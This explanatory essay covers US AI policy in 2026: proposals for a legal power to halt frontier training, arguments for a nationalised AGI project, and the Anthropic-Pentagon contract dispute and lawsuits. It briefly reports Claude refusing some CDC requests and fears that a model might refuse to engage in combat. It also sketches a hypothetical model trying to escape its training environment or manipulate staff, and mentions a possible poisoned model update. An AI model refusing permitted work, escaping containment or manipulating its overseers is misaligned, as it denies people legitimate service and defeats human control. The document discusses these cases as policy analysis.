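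### Whether a power to halt is enough

Critics on the other side think Amodei has proposed too little. Lifland reads him as suggesting that a slowdown inside the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, far more than America's lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that America was serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If those talks failed, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

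Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, because AI's benefits are large, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or say whether he would support a pause that every country joined.

Amodei and Lifland mostly disagree about how long it takes to learn to build such systems safely. Amodei's package might be enough if a few extra months per generation of models would do, but it would only postpone the problem if learning takes closer to a decade. Nobody has good evidence for either figure. But Lifland's plan needs domestic legal authority too, because a president who couldn't stop American laboratories would have little to offer China in a negotiation.

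A more practical criticism concerns what Anthropic asks for in private. The October draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In November Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). After the draft leaked, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise its language on state laws, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, maintains that Anthropic's lobbying still aims at minimal oversight. Tech Trenches also notes that the speed limit has no bill text, sponsor or committee.

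### The law now in force

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a licence to train a frontier model. The EU's AI Act goes furthest, allowing the European Commission to order a general-purpose model off the European market and to fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

American states have concentrated on requiring AI companies to disclose information, with penalties for those that don't. Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, and Anthropic supported all three. California's full requirements apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

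Representative Lori Trahan said in June that no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong, according to thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on regulating companies, agreed with her. He argued that frontier development is plainly interstate commerce, so a federal law should replace state ones, a conclusion Amodei resists. Trump's June executive order asked for voluntary government access to new models but did not require developers to seek approval, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New Models*.

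The administration nevertheless found a way to stop Anthropic's models in June. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Ted Lieu, the Commerce Department had to resort, awkwardly, to an export law. In July Lieu proposed a bill that would require companies to report incidents to the government and prepare responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. Washington therefore already has an improvised power to halt models, but without the defined procedure that Amodei wants or any published standard of risk. This weakens the idea that it must choose between having such a power and having none.

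### Military systems

The EU Act's military exemption applies to private suppliers as well as public bodies, but only for systems with no civilian use. A general-purpose model sold to the European public stays within the Act even if an army also buys it, but a version built only for a defence ministry would be exempt.

California's SB 53 has a similar effect by different means. It requires developers to assess catastrophic risks but excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of those risks. A company that trains a large model for both businesses and the Pentagon must still publish its safety framework, but it doesn't have to treat the Pentagon's lawful use of the model as a catastrophic risk, however destructive that use is. No state could fill this gap by regulating federal operations directly, because the US Constitution forbids it.

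That leaves some of the most strategic uses outside these laws, including targeting, offensive cyber operations and classified versions of commercial models. The Pentagon's own directives, its contracts and the laws of war still apply, but no independent regulator tests the systems before the armed forces use them. Amodei's testing proposal wouldn't necessarily change this, because it covers the dangers a model poses to national security, not what the country's own forces do with it. In June he separately proposed that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers.

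### Washington since the election

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. The appointment doesn't create a licensing authority. Any power to refuse or halt a training run would have to come from a new act of Congress or an existing statute, such as the export law the Commerce Department used in June.

Congress had passed no such law by the end of November. Its members were negotiating over three export bills that they might attach to the annual defence bill, which has to pass before the end of the year. According to The Business Times, the three bills would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, tighten restrictions on the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Anthropic and OpenAI support them. The bills would slow foreign competitors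 but would not give officials any new power over American training runs.

A bill on the developers themselves will probably have to wait for the new Congress in January. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said AI will be a top priority for the new majority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress enacted. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on safety.

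## The case for a government-run or nationalised programme

A licensing law would leave private companies owning the leading models and the computers that run them. Some people want the government to own or direct the work itself. Their reasons differ and call for different programmes.

### Why people want one

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, made its top recommendation that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. According to MeriTalk, it wanted the Pentagon to give AI a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, and Congress to allow multiyear contracts. Companies would have received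 more public money, but the commission didn't ask the government to take over any of them.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this kind of plan but sets out three assumptions its supporters have to make. The first is that AGI would give whoever gets it first a decisive strategic advantage, meaning economic and technological superiority that turns into military superiority. The second is that a country's security depends on who holds that advantage. The third is that a rival is already racing or is about to start, since otherwise there is no need to hurry. Even if all three are true, they are an argument for speed, which private firms might supply without a government programme.

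Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*, that China's intelligence services would make stealing the leading models their first priority, and that a private company probably couldn't stop them. Protecting the models would take strict vetting and constant monitoring of staff, secure workplaces and guarded data centres. He also thought that no chief executive should have sole command of what would be the world's most powerful weapon, since democracies have spent centuries developing ways to control armies. He expected a government project by 2027 or 2028. He wrote that it needn't mean literal nationalisation and might be a joint venture in which the laboratories dealt with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

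*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that all the frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party. The research organisation RAND found that companies may need government help to stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model. But companies can get help with security without coming under public control. Lockheed Martin, which is owned by shareholders, protects classified aircraft designs under Pentagon rules. Public control doesn't guarantee security either. Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Manhattan Project's bomb design to the Soviet Union while the US Army was guarding it.

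The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to private ownership as such. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He writes that the public can't see inside the laboratories, so it has to wonder whether they are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout. He replied three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, that the issue was "a sovereignty question" and that the owners should get nothing.

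Ackerman's argument doesn't depend on a race with China or on weak security, but it must show why regulation wouldn't be enough, since a government that can halt a company already has authority over its owners. The best answer is that ownership would let the government choose what to build, while regulation only lets it forbid things. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues, however, that companies designed AI to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that a new owner wouldn't alter that. Public ownership would affect the direction of development only if the government ordered something different.

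In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose nationalizing the two companies if they lose investors' support. They hope that public models could serve democratic values instead of profits. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

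### What a central project would consist of

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed description of a centralised programme, but takes no position on whether the United States should have one. A single organisation would train the frontier models, probably with many of the staff who now work for competing laboratories. A civilian board of technical experts would oversee it, with power under an act of Congress to approve or refuse each training run at a new scale of compute and each important internal use of a model.

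Several other bodies would watch the builders. An audit team would check that they followed the safety rules. A separate risk team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage but have no say in how to manage it. An intelligence division, also independent, would track China's progress so that the builders couldn't exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress for some of the risks they had taken.

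Suppose that during a training run a junior engineer sees the model trying to break out of its environment. She calls a duty officer, who has had no contact with the model and so can't have been manipulated by it, and the run stops. Within an hour she explains her reasons to the audit and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, they tell the board and a senior official in the executive branch within a few more hours. Before the board decides whether to resume, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The president could also order a halt. Even without an emergency, the board would need a supermajority to let work continue at four points: before pretraining, after it, before internal use, and before the model gets access to new systems or data.

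Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed these rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. That makes it almost the opposite of the programme the commission recommended, although both would be government projects to build AGI.

Merging the developers would make pauses easier because they would share one set of thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy has let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful rival gets ahead, and a single American project would have no domestic rival. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of the next one and eight months ahead of China. It can pause for two months before losing first place, while a merged project could pause for eight before China caught up. Aschenbrenner hopes for something similar, writing that the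 West may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety.

A law that halted every American developer at once would free the same eight months, so this advantage doesn't require a merger. But Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow once AI was improving itself, because the facts would change every week. A merged project could also share safety findings that companies now keep from each other, and it would have fewer sites to guard.

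Merging also has major drawbacks. No competitor could expose a mistake in the only frontier programme, and classification would keep most outside researchers from checking the work. Staff who had to agree on one method might abandon promising alternatives, which is why Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate team for each line of safety research. Merging would also concentrate power, and her emergency plans include one for responding to a coup from inside the project. Barnett and Scher credit a national project with a "centralized ability to implement safeguards", but they think its remaining problems, such as keeping a lead while avoiding war, are too dangerous to take on.

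### How large a training run it could attempt

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the size of the largest run known when Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published the estimate in July 2025.

The first estimate assumes that the government would spend the same share of GDP as it spent on NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme, which is 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion a year, for three years. Four-fifths would go on hardware, and each dollar would buy 30 percent more computing power every year. Running all of those chips on one model for 100 days, at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. A second estimate, extrapolated from Nvidia's sales, suggests that the country could have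 the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The headline figure lies between these two estimates.

The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply this if the government moved the project's orders to the front of the queue. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, had found that a run of the same size would probably be possible by 2030 without a national project. Berg and Ho therefore estimated that a national project would make such a run possible about two years sooner.

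Private spending has since overtaken Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion. The four largest American spenders are on course to invest about three times that amount in 2026 alone, though not all of it in frontier AI. Another $244 billion would still be useful, but no longer extraordinary. The government's main contribution would be to pool chips now spread among competitors. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year.

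Berg and Ho's estimate of a 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run by the end of 2027 now looks very unlikely. They assumed three years of concentrated spending, and the US government hasn't started a project. Reaching that scale on time would require a 200-fold increase over the compute used to train today's leading models in 13 months. Even if the government took over every company's chips, it would need time for smaller trial runs, which Berg and Ho list among the main reasons to doubt their estimate. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might prompt a national project but also cut off its chip supply.

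### Priority orders and information

A president who wanted to start a government AI project without waiting for Congress would probably first use the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fulfil them before other orders. The president could, for example, make Nvidia supply a government data centre before it supplied Microsoft. The act also lets the president control how scarce materials, services and facilities are distributed. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might use this power to reserve so much compute that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. AI companies would then remain privately owned but be unable to compete.

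It isn't clear that courts would allow this. To control the civilian market under the Defense Production Act, the president has to find that a resource is scarce and essential to defence. Ackerman's earlier Forever Wars article, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, quotes a law review's view that he can do so simply by issuing an order or memorandum. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier refuse a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that a model without its usage policy is a product it has never sold. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, threatened to use the act against the company in a contract dispute in early 2026.

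The act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in October 2023 to order developers to report their plans and safety tests for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a later president could issue a similar one without a new law. Such reports would help officials decide when to intervene but wouldn't give them the power to do so.

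### Seizure, purchase and the steel case

The main legal limit on seizure comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a 1952 Supreme Court case about steel mills. In April of that year President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, because a strike threatened to interrupt supplies for the Korean War. The companies sued, and the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to seize property has to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that Truman had neither. Congress had considered a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947 and decided against it. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but the administration hadn't followed the required procedure, which it considered too slow.

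Later courts have relied heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown*. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against its will. Because Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953, a president who seized OpenAI on his own authority would probably be in the weakest position. If Congress passed a nationalisation act, *Youngstown* would be no obstacle. Ackerman has suggested restoring the lapsed power when Congress renews the Defense Production Act, and enlarging the Supreme Court, or threatening to, so that it abandons *Youngstown*.

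Even under a new act, the government would have to pay for any company it took, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", usually market value, for private property taken for public use. At its reported valuation of roughly $2 trillion, Anthropic alone would cost more than the administration's entire defence request. Buying the company by agreement would probably cost even more, since shareholders expect a premium. Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would therefore face a constitutional objection even if *Youngstown* were overturned.

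A financial crash would make all of this cheaper. Schneier and Sanders have that situation in mind, and Ackerman, in an earlier article, also expected the government to gain control when the companies asked for a bailout. General Motors is a precedent, since the government owned most of the company after rescuing it in 2009. But the government can't choose when a crash will happen, so waiting for one is a poor plan for anyone who thinks the danger is urgent.

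### Atomic energy, 1946 and 1954

Congress has created a state monopoly over a new technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge of the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories from January 1947. The government owned all fissile material and nearly all the means of producing it. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons, and information about weapons and fissile material was secret from the moment anyone produced it. The act provided for compensation when the commission took property or patents. Private contractors still did much of the work, including General Electric, which ran the plutonium plant at Hanford.

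The full monopoly lasted eight years. By 1954 industry wanted to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with other countries. A new act let companies own reactors under licence and see some of the secret data. The government kept ownership of the fuel for another decade and still has a monopoly on weapons. The commission now had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, a conflict that Congress ended only in 1974 by giving regulation to a separate agency.

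Congress could similarly make the government the owner of any AI model above a certain level of capability, hire the current developers to run the data centres, and license civilian versions once the danger was better understood. Aschenbrenner expects roughly this sequence, with military uses staying under government control.

Nationalising AI would require the government to take more than it did in 1946, when it already owned the plants and no company had a business selling plutonium. AI developers have shareholders the government would have to compensate and many millions of customers who would be affected if they lost the service for eight years.

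Uranium enrichment was easy to control partly because it needed enormous plants. One participant in a discussion of *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* argues that training clusters give frontier AI a similar choke point, which electricity, aerospace and the internet lacked. Training a model does require these clusters, but a finished model can be copied in hours and run on far fewer machines. If a government created a monopoly after a model comparable to its own had become freely available, it would control only the next generation of models.

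### Control by smaller steps

The government could also gain control gradually, without deciding to nationalise anything. Cheng and Katzke call this "soft nationalization" in a 2024 paper that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. The Commerce Department's suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act were both steps of this kind. A developer that needs officials' help with exports, electricity and protection from spies may find it hard to refuse when they ask it to delay a model.

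The government could also gain some control by owning shares in companies. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) objects that recent deals have made federal ownership "feel terribly normal". The table compares three of these deals with the bill Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June.

| Company | Government's holding | Power that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 10%, in return for grants already promised | No board seat; the government votes with the board on most matters |
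| MP Materials, a rare-earths producer | Up to about 15%, held by the Pentagon | Ordinary shareholder's rights, alongside long-term supply contracts |
| US Steel | One "golden share" | Veto over decisions such as moving production abroad |
| The largest AI companies, under Sanders's bill | 50% | Voting shares, as many board seats as the other owners, and power to block decisions |

The US government has more control over US Steel through one golden share than over Intel through a tenth of the company, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to the control it gives. A golden share in an AI developer could be limited to a veto over training runs. It would cost far less than buying half the company and wouldn't put officials in charge of ordinary business.

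In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wants public ownership to spread the companies' wealth as well as give the public control. Companies would pay a one-time tax in stock to a public fund, which would make direct payments to Americans, much as Alaska pays residents from its oil revenue. He argues that the public is owed a share because developers trained their models on its books, art and conversations. *Reason* replies that influence doesn't create ownership. For anyone who wants a slower pace, the bigger problem is that the payments would grow with the companies. A government that had to cut household payments whenever it halted a profitable model would have a strong reason not to halt it.

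David Sacks opposes direct government ownership because it could lead to a "CCP-style social credit system" in America (Fortune, 2026). Later the same day, Trump said he expected to discuss a federal "partnership" with AI companies. Some senators want to limit such ownership stakes. In June a defence panel proposed guardrails for the Pentagon's equity investments, with an oversight board and compulsory briefings (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

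The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI programme. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The energy department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and AI models, many of them from private partners, to speed up research. Ackerman dismissed it as a way of giving AI companies public data. The mission does give the government computers, staff and experience that a central project would need. But it doesn't merge the frontier developers or direct their training runs, so it has little effect on how fast the leading models advance.

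### Whether a project would provoke China

Declaring a national AI project might start the race that the project was meant to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Neither would know who was ahead, and both would fear being overtaken. They might hand more nuclear decisions to machines to save time, or lose control of the AI. Chinese leaders can see a new Google model as a commercial product, but they could hardly see a secret Pentagon programme as one. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that American planners should prepare for a nuclear-armed rival to threaten strikes if it thought the project was close to success. Less drastic sabotage could come much earlier.

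Aschenbrenner argues that China will join the race anyway once it sees what the technology can do, so restraint would only give up America's lead. The history of the atomic bomb partly supports him. Soviet spies reported on the Manhattan Project while it was still secret, and Moscow began a small programme during the war. But Stalin made it a top priority only after Hiroshima, so American actions still affected the pace of Soviet work.

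A different reply is that if Washington ran the leading programme, it could offer to slow it in return for a similar promise from China. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that if the project paused for safety, it should tell China, share evidence of the danger if possible, and propose a treaty. She also wants a national laboratory to work on ways to check compliance from the start. Sharing the project with other countries might reassure China more, though it would be harder to organise.

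This second reply is better than Aschenbrenner's, but a legal power to halt private developers would let the president make much the same offer. The reply also works only if China believes the offer. A founding law that committed the programme to a race, as the commission proposed, would make that difficult. The offer would be more credible if the programme began with published limits on its own training runs, although secrecy about the models would still leave China unsure whether the limits were being kept.

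## Who decides how armed forces may use a private company's model

A government that doesn't own a frontier model has to get one from a company, and the company may attach conditions. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over two such conditions. The dispute, which was about the direction of AI development rather than its pace, began in contract talks and moved to two courts, which reached opposite results.

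### From a contract to a ban

Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon would choose and attack targets without a person's approval.

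In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January, Hegseth made that term compulsory in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email from 4 December to 4 March.

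An Anthropic executive had asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael later cited the executive's question as a reason for distrust.

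On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. He threatened otherwise to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Hegseth had said at the 24 February meeting that other vendors never raised Anthropic's concerns.

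Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." A day or two later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can dismiss the head of a supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but says it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

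Congress, the courts and the laws of war already limit what the armed forces may do. A supplier that adds its own limits imposes rules on the military that no legislature has passed. More suppliers would make this worse. If an air force used five companies' models, each with its own list of forbidden uses, its officers would have to know which model ran in which system before they could be sure an order could be carried out.

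A limit that looks clear in a contract may also be hard to apply in combat. If drones attacked a base faster than a person could approve each shot, and Claude were part of the air defences, an officer might not know whether letting the system fire by itself counted as lethal autonomous warfare. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A call could take too long during such an attack. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

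The model might also refuse without anyone at Anthropic being involved. In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A similar refusal in combat could lead to deaths. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, said the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware.

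The accountability argument is the better of the two. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem when it found out. An opaque model can also fail for reasons unrelated to its maker's policies, and an "any lawful use" clause wouldn't make it less opaque. The government's lawyers came close to admitting this when they told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. That fear is a reason to test models thoroughly or buy from another company, but it does little to justify the clause.

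### Anthropic's case

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He claimed only that a seller may refuse to supply a product for a particular use, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A seller's refusal isn't a veto if the customer can buy elsewhere, and OpenAI's deal on the same day shows that the Pentagon could.

This argument weakens as more suppliers take the same position. If every leading developer insisted on the same two exceptions, the Pentagon would have to accept them, build its own model or use a worse one. Anthropic's refusal was easier to defend because its rivals didn't join it, but that also meant the refusal did little to prevent the uses Anthropic objected to.

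Amodei's second argument was that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could kill people. He told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not from any claim to understand military operations better. A developer probably knows more than its customers about how its model fails. But the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, and armed forces often accept risks with equipment that its maker wouldn't. If reliability is the objection, the limit should end once the models are reliable enough, and the two sides would need a way to agree on when that is.

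The third argument was about surveillance. Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies can buy location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. When people had to read those records, an agency could closely follow only a few Americans. A model could combine the records with other data to build a profile of almost everyone, and each step might be legal. The term "all lawful uses" therefore protects the public only as well as the law does. In this case, that law was written assuming agencies would have too few analysts to follow most people.

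The Pentagon's best reply is that Congress should close the gap in surveillance law. That is right in principle, because a company has no special authority to decide how much surveillance Americans should accept. But until Congress acts, removing Anthropic's limit leaves only the old law to restrict surveillance. The gap is real, but Anthropic has a weaker claim to decide on surveillance, where it was making a political judgement, than on weapons, where it could rely mostly on technical knowledge.

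Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines and former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, have supported Anthropic in court. According to MeriTalk, they argue that developers will avoid building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. They also say that excluding Anthropic could deprive the country of some of its best AI while it competes with China. The list of outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) shows that retired senior officers and employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, also sided with Anthropic. Thayer filed the only brief for the Pentagon. This imbalance shows how worried others in the industry and the security establishment were, but the number of briefs on each side doesn't determine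 how the court rules.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had used two laws. One, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), lets an excluded company go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the designation under the other law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, before Lin in San Francisco, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online.

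| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Bad intent | Required | Not required |
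| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic | The government acted over a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

Lin read section 3252 as a law against hidden attacks. Congress passed it out of fear that hostile suppliers would slip malicious code into military systems, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She wrote that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

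FASCSA's definition doesn't mention an "adversary". Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, and that the company's motive is irrelevant. RedState quotes him as writing that the court had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority replied that the word doesn't always imply bad intent and that the law covers what a supplier does to a product, regardless of why.

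Both readings are possible. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and in 2018 it wrote "any person" even though an older law it could have copied said "adversary". But "otherwise manipulate", coming at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, suggests similar conduct. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

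The majority's reading is also broad. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under this definition they all manipulate their products. OpenAI also does so if the "safety layer" in its agreement blocks anything, although the Pentagon accepted that layer and has little reason to object to it. Whether a supplier counts as trusted or dangerous may then depend only on whether the Pentagon likes its restrictions.

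Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, writing that a contractor would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She believed Congress passed FASCSA to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

### The evidence

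The two courts also treated the evidence differently. Lin called the record "slim". The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the result. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic replied that it can't access, alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government produced no evidence to contradict this.

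The government then cited a different danger, that Anthropic might "poison" a later version. Lin saw no reason to expect sabotage from a company that had argued its case so openly. She also thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with that fear. The day after the designation, Michael had said a deal was close, and by April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity. Hegseth had also skipped legal safeguards. He never explained to Congress what milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence.

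The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, and they resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. The majority relied on Claude's past refusals and the argument over the overseas operation. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so Rao's description doesn't explain why Anthropic in particular should be excluded.

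The judges disagreed less about the technology than the results suggest. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the ruling, notes that the government had dropped its claim about deployed models. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could supply updates. Lin gave more weight to the fact that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. If that testing can find a hidden restriction, Lin's argument is stronger. If it can't, the majority's concern is reasonable, but the Pentagon should have the same concern about every other supplier.

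The courts also disagreed about urgency. Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the ban, since nobody had shown an emergency. Hegseth had planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. The D.C. Circuit excused the lack of notice, pointing out that the war with Iran began within days of the dispute, and found that Anthropic had a fair opportunity to respond afterwards.

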